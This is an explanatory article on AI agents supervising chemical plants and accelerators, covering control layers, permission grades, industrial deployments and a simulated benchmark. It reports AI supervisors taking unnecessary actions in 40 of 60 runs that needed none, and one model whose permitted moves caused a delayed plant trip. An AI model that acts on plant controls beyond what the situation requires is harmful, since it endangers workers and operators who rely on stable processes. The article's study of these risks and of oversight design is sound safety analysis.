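# AI agents and generative models in industrial process control: human oversight and failure risks

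## How a plant is controlled and protected, and where AI agents and generative models enter

Industrial process control keeps a chemical plant, refinery, power station or waterworks at the conditions its designers intended, and stops it safely when that fails. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, controllers compare the readings with target values, and valves, pumps and heaters correct the difference. Engineers use the term operational technology for the computers, networks and devices involved. Unlike office computing, operational technology interacts with the physical environment and can change it directly, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute.

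Researchers and companies are now adding AI agents to these systems. An agent is software that observes a situation, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out through tools. Most recent agents rely on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications and placed 75% of the systems at the prototype or early validation stage. Only 9.1% came with evidence oriented towards deployment. A few companies, however, already let agents act on running plants.

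An agent of this kind is added to layers of control and protection that work without it. Its safety depends largely on which of those layers it can influence and which would still work if it were wrong.

### The layers around one reactor

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) simulates a stirred tank in which two chemicals react and give off heat. One valve lets the feed in, a pump draws off the product, and a second valve sets the flow of coolant through a jacket around the tank. Sensors measure the temperature and the liquid level.

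The heat makes such a reactor dangerous. Most reactions speed up as they get hotter, and a faster reaction gives off more heat, so if the coolant cannot remove the heat fast enough, the temperature rises faster and faster, which engineers call a runaway. In December 2007, the cooling failed on a 2,500-gallon reactor at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, during the company's 175th batch of a gasoline additive. Above 390 °F (199 °C), slightly over the normal production temperature, a second heat-producing reaction began. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the reactor burst about ten minutes after operators first reported the cooling problem, killing four employees (CSB, 2009).

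Several layers stand between a fault like that and an explosion:

| Layer | What it does at the reactor | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and valves | Measure temperature and level; move feed and coolant | Continuous |
| Regulatory control | Holds each measurement at its target | Seconds |
| Model predictive control | Chooses several targets together, within limits | Minutes |
| Operator with alarms | Finds the cause, starts spare equipment, cuts the feed | Minutes |
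| Safety instrumented system | Shuts the reactor down at a hard limit | Seconds |
| Relief devices | Let pressure out of the vessel | Open at a set pressure, without a computer |

A regulatory loop ties one measurement to one valve or pump. The target it tries to hold is its setpoint. In the reactor, one loop holds the feed flow, another the level, and a third holds the temperature by moving the coolant valve. The usual rule is proportional-integral control:

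$$u = b + K_p\,e + \frac{K_p}{T_i}\int e\,dt, \qquad e = \text{setpoint} - \text{measurement}$$

Here $u$ is the valve position and $b$ its resting value. The term with $K_p$ responds to the present error. The integral adds up past errors at a rate set by $T_i$, so even a small offset eventually moves the valve. For cooling, $K_p$ is negative because a reactor above its setpoint makes $e$ negative, and the valve must then open further.

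Real control loops act within seconds, but simulated ones often take longer steps. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) updates its loops every 36 seconds on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated plant with an exothermic (heat-producing) reactor. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) updates them every minute in a plant built around a reactor that needs heating instead of cooling. The process responds more slowly than its controllers. After a setpoint change, the eight loops in that plant took 8 to 33 minutes to settle.

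A loop of this sort responds only to its own measurement. If the coolant valve sticks shut, the controller keeps signaling it to open further, but no coolant flows. If the temperature sensor reads too low, the controller will close the valve even though the reactor is already too hot.

According to AIChE's *Understand Advanced Process Control*, regulatory controllers handle variables one at a time, while the advanced layer above them accounts for how a whole set of variables relates to the unit's performance. The advanced layer usually uses model predictive control, which forecasts from a model of the plant how temperature, level and flow will respond to a series of moves, and computes the best series that stays within the limits. It then applies only the first move, measures again and repeats the calculation. At the reactor, it might raise the feed and lower the temperature setpoint together,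 so that the reaction never gives off more heat than the jacket can remove. The advanced layer sends its decisions to the loops below as setpoints, and Control Global's *Plant-Wide Control Approach* describes the same arrangement for every pair of neighbouring layers. Further up, an economic optimiser revises production targets every few hours or days, according to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023). Choosing setpoints and operating modes for the regulatory loops is called supervisory control, whether software or a person does it.

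Not every plant has all of this working. Alhazmi notes that composition analysers are often out of service and that operators often leave the advanced loops in manual. When the automatic layers cannot correct a problem, an alarm alerts the operator in the control room, who has to deal with it. An alarm comes on when a measurement crosses a warning limit, which engineers place inside the shutdown limit to leave some time for a response. The operator has to choose that response, and acknowledging the alarm changes nothing in the reactor. One failed pump can set off several alarms at once, so the operator has to work back from them to the cause.

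If that fails, the safety instrumented system acts. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it automatically shuts down, or "trips", the equipment when a measured value crosses a hard limit. Alhazmi's reactor trips at 175 °C or at a pressure of 3,000 kPa. The plant of Vyas and Mercangöz has 11 such protective functions, which use the true state of the simulated process rather than the possibly faulty readings that the controllers use. Each function latches. For example, the heated reactor trips at 348 K (75 °C), and nobody can reset the trip until the temperature has fallen below 345 K. In their simulation, the regulatory loop makes a request, a supervisor (human or agent) may change it within set bounds, and the safety system can override both. A trip still depends on the physical condition of the equipment, because a blocked vent stays blocked even when the trip commands it fully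 open.

Relief valves and bursting discs come last. Pressure alone opens them, but they help only if they are large enough. In November 2024 a reactor making caramel colouring exploded at the Givaudan plant in Louisville, Kentucky, and killed two workers. The sugar ingredient had undergone a runaway decomposition, which caused the explosion, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Final Report on Fatal 2024 Explosion* (2026). The emergency relief system needed to be four times larger, according to the final report, quoted in Safety and Health Magazine's *Fatal blast leads to call for better awareness of equipment limitations*.

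People also switch off layers of protection. AIChE (2019) describes an accident at a plant that nominally had several layers, where the process material solidified unless steam pressure kept it moving. On the day of the accident, the pressure control was in manual, the high-pressure trip was in bypass, and staff had disabled the relief valves because they had leaked.

Network engineers divide the same equipment into levels using the Purdue model. Sensors and valves are at level 0, the local controllers that run the regulatory loops are at level 1, and the operators' screens and supervisory systems for one process are at level 2. Site-wide systems, such as the archive of plant data, are at level 3, and business networks are at levels 4 and 5. Guidance for critical infrastructure from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, places predictive machine learning mostly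 at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on exported data. An agent that changes reactor setpoints does not fit that pattern, because its model may run in a distant data centre while its commands take effect at level 2 or below.

### What an agent does in one decision cycle

Henkel and colleagues count a system as an agent only if the model is central to interpreting the situation and to selecting and executing the action. A chatbot that answers operators' questions about a manual does not meet this definition. In practice, the boundary is not sharp. *AI Agents and Agentic AI* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree, which increases with the difficulty of the goals and surroundings, the system's ability to adapt, and its independence from human help.

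Alhazmi's system shows the cycle in detail. A new alarm starts it, or failing that a routine check every two hours, and at least 15 minutes must pass between decisions. Ordinary software first writes a summary of the plant for the model, with the recent readings, the active alarms, the current setpoints and the agent's own earlier actions. It also does some arithmetic on the model's behalf. For each variable with a trip limit it estimates the time remaining,

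$$t_{\text{limit}} = \frac{m}{s}$$

where $m$ is the distance to the limit and $s$ the speed of approach. A reactor at 165 °C that warms by 5 °C an hour has two hours left before a trip at 175 °C.

The wording of this summary affected the model's performance considerably. An early version showed the target for the product's composition only as a number next to the measured value. In one scenario the main model, Claude Sonnet-5, did not correct the deviation and left the product 13.6 percentage points off target. Alhazmi then rewrote the summary to include the deviation explicitly, and the error in that scenario fell to 0.2 points with the same model and instructions.

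The model reads the summary and reasons by generating text about possible causes. It can call a tool by writing a structured request that other software executes. The tool here is a simulation that forecasts the effect of a candidate action over a period of 15 minutes to 12 hours. The model then chooses one diagnosis from a list of twelve and proposes one action. It may change one of nine setpoints, switch on a control loop that engineers have prepared, run an approved procedure such as a 25% production cut, order a controlled shutdown, or leave the plant alone. It cannot move a valve directly. A separate program checks the proposal, and an accepted action reaches the simulated plant three minutes later.

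The agent of Vyas and Mercangöz works similarly but may send up to three commands together, for instance starting a spare pump while changing a setpoint. Their simulation pauses while the model generates its response, so the results don't show whether the agent would be fast enough for a running plant. Vyas and colleagues report some timings for their agent, which supervised a small mixing unit as well as the cooled reactor. On the mixing unit, GPT-4.1-mini took 2.4 seconds to plan and 2.2 seconds to choose an action. That would be fast enough for supervisory decisions, which come minutes apart, but too slow for a regulatory loop.

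### Why identical inputs can lead to different actions

Give the same model the same summary twice and it may propose different things. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a score $z_i$ for every token it could write next and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The setting $T$, called the temperature although it is not a physical temperature, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose the choice has narrowed to "reduce", with a score of 2.0, and "hold", with 1.8. At $T = 1$ the model writes "reduce" 55% of the time and "hold" 45%.

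A one-word difference in a model's output might not matter in an essay, but in an agent it can lead to a different tool call and, from there, to a different course of events. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that other software turns the agent's text into an action, the action changes what the agent observes next, and that observation becomes part of the next input.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always take the token with the highest score, which removes the deliberate randomness but not quite all of the variation. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round, the order slightly changes the sum. When the top two scores nearly tie, a difference in the last digit is enough to swap them, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy*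 (2026). On a real plant, outputs can also vary because noisy sensors seldom give identical inputs and because suppliers update their models.

Vyas and colleagues ran each fault ten times with each model. GPT-4o-mini recovered the mixing unit from a degraded pump in five of the ten runs and from a sensor fault in six, while GPT-4.1-mini succeeded every time on both. These are small, older models, and a stronger one would probably vary less, but a single successful run is still weak evidence that the next will succeed. Alhazmi's results have the same weakness, because each model was tested only once on each combination of scenario and measurement noise.

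### How it differs from an optimiser or a trained controller

Conventional optimisation, including model predictive control, uses an explicit objective, explicit limits and the equations of a plant model. An engineer can inspect all three, and the same inputs give practically the same answer.

Reinforcement learning finds a control rule by trial and error. The program tries actions, usually in a simulation, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually adjusts a function that maps measurements to actions. Vyas and colleagues write that the process industries have adopted it slowly because it needs many trials, what it learns for one system transfers poorly to another, and someone has to design the reward carefully.

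A language-model agent can work without that training. Alhazmi did no task-specific training and instead put a description of the plant into the model's instructions, so only that description has to be regenerated for another process. The agent can also use written procedures and give reasons that an operator can read, though a plausible reason does not prove that the action is right. However, it provides no equation that an engineer could use to show that its actions will respect a limit. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) therefore bases its safety argument on a fixed, rule-based gate outside the model and requires the model only to produce a structured proposal with its reasons.

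### Three jobs for generative models

Language models are one kind of generative model. Generative models produce new text, code, designs or data resembling what they learned from. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into data step by step, are another kind. In process plants, generative models do three jobs, some more developed than others. Chew, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *AI in chemical engineering*, report that generative AI already supports documentation and safety workflows, while autonomous operation remains largely at the research stage.

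The agent described above proposes actions. Its typical error is a permitted, sensible-looking move that is unnecessary or makes matters worse. Alhazmi included 60 runs in which the regulatory loops would have kept the plant within its limits unaided, and the models intervened in 40 of them.

Engineers also use generative models to write control code, operating procedures and drafts of hazard studies. The typical error is fluent text or code that contains an invented detail, such as a shutdown step that relies on a valve the plant does not have, or that omits a condition the plant depends on.

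The remaining job is to imitate the plant, for example to forecast how the reactor would respond to less coolant or to produce artificial records of rare faults. Models used this way typically err by producing a realistic-looking but wrong response to conditions missing from their training data. An accurate model can also become less accurate as equipment ages or the process changes.

Such an imitation may form part of a digital twin, a simulation kept in step with a particular plant through its measurements. Many twins contain only physical equations and no generative model. Vyas and colleagues use stricter definitions, in which a digital model has no automatic link to the plant, a digital shadow receives data from it automatically, and only a digital twin exchanges data automatically in both directions. Vendors and researchers often use "digital twin" loosely, so readers may need to check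 which of these they mean. In the experiments of Alhazmi and of Vyas and Mercangöz, the simulation that tests the agent's proposals is an exact copy of the simulated plant, whereas no real site has an exact simulation of its plant.

### Why a mistake here is different from one in an office

A wrong setpoint starts changing temperatures and levels as soon as the control loops receive it, and restoring the old value does not reverse reactions that have already happened or recover material that has escaped. An office worker who finds an invented figure in a report, by contrast, can usually correct it before it hurts anyone.

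A change can also cause damage hours later in another part of the plant. In one of Alhazmi's runs, the feed composition was varying at random, a disturbance that the regulatory loops could absorb, and the reactor pressure was close to normal. The model GLM-5.2 nevertheless diagnosed a compound fault and took five actions between hours 4.0 and 9.6, including a 25% production cut. Each action passed the automatic check, but together they set off a slow swing in the liquid levels downstream. At hour 16.5, almost seven hours after the last action, the level in the stripper, a vessel that purifies the product, fell low enough to trip the plant. Anyone watching only the reactor would have had little reason to connect the trip with the earlier actions.

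Other emergencies leave only minutes to respond. In Louisville the control system commanded the vent fully open at 2:40 p.m., but the pressure kept rising. Workers added cooling water at 2:49 and the relief valve opened at 2:54, which lowered the pressure only temporarily, according to the local broadcaster WDRB. T2 had about ten minutes. Alhazmi's agent has to wait at least 15 minutes between decisions, so it could not have corrected a wrong first response to a cooling failure like T2's in time. The operator, the safety system and the relief devices have to handle an emergency that fast, and the agent must not weaken any of them beforehand.

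## Deciding what the agent may do

The harm a wrong decision can do depends on what the agent has permission to change. Most designs fit one of four grades of authority, which look like this at the cooled reactor:

| Grade of authority | At the reactor | What an error can do | When it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only adviser | Reads the measurements and tells the operator what is probably wrong | Mislead the operator, or leave a real fault unmentioned | When someone acts on the advice, or when the missed fault sets off an alarm |
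| Proposals approved one by one | Asks to lower the feed setpoint and waits for the operator | Anything the operator lets through | Minutes to hours after approval |
| Setpoint changes within fixed limits | Lowers the feed setpoint itself, inside a range that engineers have set | Push the plant towards a trip through moves that are each permitted | Minutes at the reactor, hours further downstream |
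| Direct writes to valves | Moves the coolant valve itself | Remove the cooling, with no control loop to restore it | Seconds in the coolant flow, minutes in the temperature |

An agent that only advises cannot operate the equipment, so its errors affect the reactor only through a person, but they can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose deposits build up in the cooling jacket (fouling). The temperature loop compensates by opening the coolant valve further, so the temperature looks normal. If the agent attributes the higher valve reading to a faulty position sensor, an operator who believes it will leave the feed rate unchanged. The mistake becomes apparent only once the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to rise.

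Operator approval makes a bad change less likely but does not reduce its effect. Once the operator accepts a wrong feed setpoint, the reactor responds as if the agent had acted alone. Approval also takes time. If a fault will trip the reactor in ten minutes, the agent's analysis, the operator's check and the plant's response must all fit within that time.

With fixed limits, nobody looks at the individual change, so a lot depends on how engineers draw the limits. Restricting the size of each change is not enough. If the agent may move a setpoint $r$ by at most $\Delta$ at a time, then $n$ changes in the same direction can move it by

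$$|r_n - r_0| = n\,\Delta$$

If $\Delta$ = 2 °C and the agent makes a decision every 15 minutes, it can raise the temperature setpoint by 8 °C in an hour without breaking the rule, so the setpoint also needs an absolute range. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also recommends limiting how often an agent may issue commands. A setpoint within these limits can still be wrong for the current conditions, like the accepted actions that led to a delayed trip in Alhazmi's simulated plant.

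An agent that moves the coolant valve directly has to replace the temperature loop, which would otherwise correct a bad position within seconds. A language model is too slow to do this job. If the agent crashes or loses its connection, the valve stays in its last position unless another controller takes over.

Engineers can assign these grades action by action. The same agent might be allowed to read everything and adjust one setpoint freely, but have to ask before changing the production rate. Software outside the model has to enforce these permissions, because the model may fail to follow an instruction in a prompt. Du and colleagues describe APEXA, a system for analysing X-ray data in which five specialised agents share 60 tools, but each can use only those for its own job. The agent that moves motors has no tool for overwriting files, so it cannot destroy data that way even if it reasons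 badly.

### Three patterns of recovery, and when not to use an agent

How much authority an agent needs depends on the job. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) deals with recovery from faults that the plant's fixed logic has no prepared answer for, when someone has to bring the plant to a safe operating mode without shutting it down. It describes three patterns.

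In discrete routing, the plant has a finite number of operating modes and the agent chooses a route through them. One example is a mixing unit that fills three tanks and then empties them, one after another, into a fourth. If the main pump fails or its line clogs, the agent should switch to the bypass pump. If only a sensor is faulty, the main route still works and switching is unnecessary. An agent can pick the wrong route, activate the wrong valves for the route it picked, or name a valve that does not exist. Because these actions are discrete, engineers can't constrain them by limiting step size and must list the permitted transitions instead.

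The second pattern is continuous setpoint adaptation, as in the fouled reactor. Once the coolant valve is fully open, asking for a lower temperature achieves nothing, so the agent must reduce the feed so that the reaction gives off less heat. Vyas and colleagues think a language model is useful for this kind of judgement, where the agent accepts less output instead of demanding more cooling. The typical errors are setting a target that the plant cannot reach and taking too long to recover.

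Most real plants need a hybrid, in which the agent first changes the operating mode and then adjusts setpoints within the new mode. This adds the risk that the agent confuses the two stages. For example, it might take an off-target temperature just after the switch as proof that the switch was wrong, and reverse it. A plant could require an operator's approval for the mode change and then let the agent tune the setpoints within limits.

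Vyas and colleagues insist that the language model never holds execution authority. They mean that a separate program must accept each proposal, and that an engineered fallback takes over after too many rejections. No person need be involved, so such a system belongs with those that change setpoints within fixed limits rather than those whose proposals an operator approves.

They also name three situations in which an agent is the wrong tool:

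- **A rule table already covers the problem.** If the coolant pump stops and the answer is always to start the spare, an agent only adds the chance of a different answer.
- **The process needs a reaction within milliseconds.** The call to the language model would use up the available time many times over. Slow supervisory tasks, which allow tens of seconds per decision, can tolerate even a model in a distant data centre.
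- **The faults are few and known.** Engineers can then write a fixed response to each one and test it.

Cost is another reason to use a rule table instead of an agent of this kind. The agent needs a structured description of the plant's equipment, interlocks and operating limits, which Vyas and colleagues expect to be the largest expense of deployment. A rule table needs much less. Where an agent is still worth having, Du and colleagues prefer that it run an existing, validated routine, if there is one, rather than invent its own procedure.

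### What is running in plants

The clearest case of direct authority over valves uses reinforcement learning and no language model. At the Yokkaichi plant of the Japanese company ENEOS Materials, a program from the automation supplier Yokogawa moves two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust those valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Conventional control had not worked for this task. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the company had looked for such a case and did not want to replace control loops that already worked.

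ENEOS increased the program's authority in steps. The program first learned on a simulator built from plant data, and engineers reviewed its behaviour. For six months it only made recommendations, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system. It then controlled the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023), and Sakura reported in 2026 that it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. It directly controls only two valves, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can switch the program off and return to conventional control.

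Operators did not always feel free to stop the AI. During the 35 days, they phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The plant's own staff give this account in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, and add that operators have since become comfortable with the AI. A plant that relies on an off switch should tell its operators in advance that they may use it without asking.

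Both companies report that the program cut steam use by 40%. Yokogawa's baseline is the steam that manual control had used to maintain the liquid level, not the plant's total steam use. No independent party has published a measurement, and Yokogawa sponsored the 2026 account in Control Global. The four years of operation are stronger evidence than the reported saving, since a plant owner has little reason to keep a controller that harms product quality, but they cover only one task on one column.

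Saudi Aramco has since used the same kind of program for a larger job. In October 2025, Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* reported that several coordinated agents directly controlled acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant. This process uses an amine solvent to remove carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Aramco and Yokogawa introduced the agents in three phases. Oilfield Technology's *Aramco and Yokogawa achieve a major milestone* reported initial results, again the companies' own figures, of 10–15% lower amine and steam use and about 5% lower power use, with a detailed evaluation still under way.

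The much-publicised "autonomous control room" at Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, Borouge announced that it had completed a proof of concept with the automation supplier Honeywell (*Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility*, 2026). The trial took place during 2025 on a working cracker, a unit that breaks hydrocarbons into smaller molecules such as ethylene. It indicated "potential" efficiency gains of up to 20% and operating cost cuts of up to 15%, with 20% less downtime, according to Middle East AI News' *Borouge completes AI autonomous operations proof of concept*. These figures are projections, not savings that Borouge has made.

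In June 2026 Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, the product behind the trial, and planned to sell it from the third quarter. An executive said it "brings autonomous control rooms into production". In the same announcement, however, Honeywell describes the Borouge installation as a live proof of concept and Borouge's next step as further demonstration. Honeywell mentions both recommendations and automated decisions, but does not specify which setpoints or valves the software may change or which actions an operator must approve. A prospective buyer would need a written specification of these limits.

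Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Borouge collaborates with Yokogawa on autonomous AI control room* described Yokogawa's own project at Borouge, a planned proof of concept that would predict anomalies and so allow faster corrective action. In *Yokogawa showcases AI-enabled autonomous technologies at ADIPEC*, Waters reports that the company presented alarm software, inspection robots and a new centre of excellence at the ADIPEC energy exhibition in November 2026, but no results from a plant. The Borouge announcement is therefore not yet evidence that Yokogawa's agents can run a control room.

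Particle accelerators offer the best-documented examples of language-model agents with access to live controls. Like chemical plants, they have large control systems and expensive downtime. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a software framework in which the agent writes its complete plan before it uses any tool, so that an operator can edit or reject the plan. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses the framework at the Advanced Light Source, an accelerator in California that produces X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) reports that a mistake that interrupts the beam means losing at least 30 minutes and sometimes several hours. The laboratory therefore requires an operator's approval for every write to the control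 system.

In the main demonstration, a user asked the agent to vary the gap of certain magnets and measure the effect on beam size. The agent found the right channels, looked up the range of past settings, wrote the control script, ran it and plotted the results. Hellert and colleagues estimate that this cut an expert's preparation from several hours to a few minutes, while the measurement still took about an hour. The script moved each device through 30 positions and back again, so one approval could authorize about 60 setpoint changes per device. An operator who approves "every write" this way is checking a program, which takes longer than checking a single number and requires someone who can read the code.

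The agent's level of authority can also change while Osprey is running. A user can type a short command to turn on plan review or make approval selective, without changing the deployment settings. This is convenient in a laboratory, but in a hazardous plant it would let someone raise the agent's authority mid-shift, so engineers would have to lock the setting or at least record every change to it.

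Several other accelerators now use Osprey, among them the Advanced Photon Source at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, where Du and colleagues work. Most of that installation is read-only. The agent once searched two years of records for beam monitors that kept dropping out, and identified the worst units for repair at the next maintenance period. Osprey can also let the agent write its own control logic and change setpoints directly, but Argonne restricts it to well-defined measurement procedures, with a list of permitted channels and limits for each. Argonne is cautious partly because every experiment depends on the machine's single control system, which has a few million channels, and partly because Osprey cannot yet resolve conflicts between two agents that try to control the same subsystem.

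### How common closed-loop authority is

Control is closed-loop when the agent's output reaches the plant without a person in between. Nobody seems to have counted how many plants allow this. TechTarget reports that industrial use of agents in production remains limited and refers to an unnamed 2026 qualitative study. This is very probably *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), since the barriers TechTarget lists match those in the paper. *Agentic AI in Industry* draws on interviews with 16 practitioners from 12 companies about using language models to develop software, and does not cover process control.

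On the study's scale from 0 to 5, seven companies had reached level 1, where staff use AI assistants, and four had reached level 2, where agents handle bounded tasks such as code review. One had reached level 3, where several agents work under human coordination. None reported production use at the two highest levels, where agents build or repair whole systems.

The reasons may still carry over to plants. One company under safety regulation had built agents that drafted risk assessments, but could not document the limits of the agents' behaviour, which safety work required. A participant explained that users need to know "the bugs or the weaknesses in that tool". Agents had advanced furthest on work close to code, where compilers and tests catch some errors, and a plant has fewer such checks.

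Surveys of manufacturers report higher numbers but define adoption more broadly. *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (MIT Technology Review Insights, 2026) cites a 2026 Manufacturing Leadership Council survey in which 66% of manufacturers said they were using or planning to use agentic AI in their operations, and 40% expected some degree of factory autonomy by 2030. The 66% includes manufacturers that were only planning to use agentic AI, and "operations" can include scheduling a repair. The article is sponsored content for AVEVA, which sells industrial software.

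The named cases suggest that closed-loop authority is rare. ENEOS and Aramco report reinforcement-learning agents in direct control, and Borouge has tested a system whose exact authority is unknown. None of these companies describes a language-model agent that changes setpoints at a working chemical plant without approval. Such agents may exist unannounced, since companies have little reason to publish how they run their plants. The research literature also suggests that closed-loop authority is rare, since most of the systems Henkel and colleagues reviewed were still at an early stage.

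### Whether to grant more autonomy

Supporters of greater autonomy often start with the retirement of experienced operators. Honeywell argues that agents can help less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. Masataka Masutani, a division director at ENEOS Materials, also mentioned the loss of experienced staff when his company adopted its system, according to Yokogawa. But these experts are also the most likely to notice when an agent is wrong. ENEOS relied on its operators' knowledge during the six months when the system made recommendations, and a plant that waits until its experts have left cannot do the same. Retirement is therefore a good reason to begin a trial soon, but a weaker reason to grant the agent authority soon.

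Operator overload is another argument against requiring a person to approve each decision. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*, reports chief executive Vimal Kapur as saying that people in refineries and elsewhere can no longer keep up with the exceptions that automation leaves to them. A decision every 15 minutes, as on the ENEOS column, makes 96 a day. Someone who has to approve that many similar proposals will probably stop reading them carefully, so for such work a tested agent with fixed limits may be safer than a nominal human check.

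But Kapur is talking about exceptions, while the ENEOS program proved itself on a repetitive task. Unusual faults give operators the most trouble, and agents have the shortest record of handling them. AVEVA's chief product officer, Rob McGreevy, expects AI to remain mostly advisory for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only in narrow, highly repetitive tasks, according to MIT Technology Review Insights. Honeywell is also cautious about Forge Cognition, its new AI platform for operating buildings, even though a wrong decision in an office building would usually do less harm than one in a refinery. *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's chief technology officer says humans will run the platform for now.

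An agent that acts before an alarm could also prevent a shutdown and the lost production that follows. In Honeywell's pilots, the software predicted alarm incidents an average of 5–10 minutes ahead, which is little time for an operator who is busy elsewhere. But acting on a false prediction also reduces production, and Honeywell gives no figure for false predictions. They could matter a great deal, given how often Alhazmi's models intervened when the plant needed no help.

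All three arguments are stronger for some actions than for others, and time is a reasonable way to tell them apart. An agent can act without approval if people or ordinary controllers would notice an error and undo it before it did harm:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{undo}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The ENEOS column appears suitable for agent control, because the program keeps the liquid level within 5% of its target and operators who see it drift can go back to conventional control. The reactor's coolant valve is not suitable, because a runaway reaction can destroy the vessel within minutes, and reopening the valve may no longer stop it.

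For the cooled reactor, this suggests that an agent should start by only giving advice, with operators entering the changes they accept, as at ENEOS. If its advice proves reliable over some months, engineers could let it adjust the feed setpoint within a narrow range. They should still approve changes of operating mode, which are rarer and harder to reverse, and leave the coolant valve to the temperature loop. The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies are more cautious and mostly advise keeping language models away from the controls.

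## Comparing the agent with conventional control before it is installed

An agent that keeps a simulated plant running may add nothing, because ordinary control or a short script might have kept it running too. Engineers considering an agent need to test those alternatives on the same faults. Alhazmi, who works at the Saudi chemical company SABIC, did this with the language-model supervisor described earlier. Two write-ups of the experiment give different figures in places. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, concludes that the model "matched the plant's expert-engineered advanced control". This is true if one counts only the runs that avoided a shutdown, but by that measure a script of nine fixed rules matched the advanced control too.

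### The plant and its two control schemes

The Eastman Company offered the Tennessee Eastman process to control researchers as a test problem in the early 1990s. Eastman modelled it on a real process and altered some details to protect its trade secrets, according to *Features of Linear Models that May Compromise Model-Based, Plant-Wide Control Techniques* (2022). Four gases, labelled A, C, D and E, react to form two liquid products, G and H. *SensorSCAN* (2022) lists five main units: a reactor, a condenser, a separator that splits vapour from liquid, a compressor that recycles gas, and a stripper. Because unreacted gas returns to the reactor, a disturbance in one unit can travel round the plant and come back. The plant will not stay at its operating point without controllers.

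The controllers read 41 measurements and adjust 12 valves and other devices. The plant trips if the reactor's pressure or temperature goes outside its limits, or if the reactor, the separator or the stripper holds too much or too little liquid. The stripper, for example, must hold between 1 and 8 cubic metres.

Alhazmi took the conventional control from a strategy that N. Lawrence Ricker published in 1996. It consists of regulatory loops, composition trims and override loops. The trims adjust the feeds to keep the mixture of reactants right, which also keeps the product on grade. The overrides cut production when a measurement approaches its limit. Alhazmi ran this full scheme as one comparator. The language model supervised a reduced version with the trims and overrides switched off. The model could switch either of them on during a run, but not off again.

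### Permitted actions and the simulation check

The model could make at most 12 decisions in a run and take one action at each, from the short list described earlier. It could switch on the two added control loops. The approved procedures were cutting production by 25% or 50%, lowering the pressure, and holding the plant at its lowest stable rate.

Every proposal then had to pass a pre-execution check, an automatic test that stands between the model and the plant. The first part of the check compares the proposal with fixed limits on a setpoint's range, the size of each move, the waiting time between moves and the number of actions in a run. The second part is a simulation, which the check runs only for setpoint changes and for switching on the additions. It forecasts the next six hours twice, once with the proposed action and once with no action, and vetoes the proposal in any of three cases:

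- The plant trips with the action but not without it.
- The plant trips either way, but more than 0.1 hours (six minutes) sooner with the action.
- The action pushes the pressure or temperature margin below a preset minimum, by more than inaction would.

The rules compare an action with doing nothing, so an action can pass without solving the problem. If the plant would trip in 3.0 hours without intervention, a setpoint change that postpones the trip to 5.0 hours passes, while one that brings it forward to 2.8 hours does not. The third rule also doesn't cover liquid levels, so a level can move a long way towards its limit without a veto, provided it doesn't reach the limit within six hours.

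### Thirteen scenarios

Each scenario lasted 48 simulated hours, and Alhazmi ran it three times with different measurement noise. A number called a seed fixes the noise, so every competitor was tested on the same 39 combinations of scenario and noise.

Five scenarios needed no action from a supervisor, because the reduced control could absorb the disturbance. A typical case is a sudden change in cooling water temperature. The cooling loop compensates by moving its valve, and the plant's behaviour otherwise changes little, as *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) explains.

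Another five were dangerous, and all of them ended in a trip on high reactor pressure under the reduced control. Four involved an imbalance in the reactants: one on its own, one with a second disturbance, one at lower severity, and one at raised production. The fifth was a loss of feed while the plant ran at maximum production.

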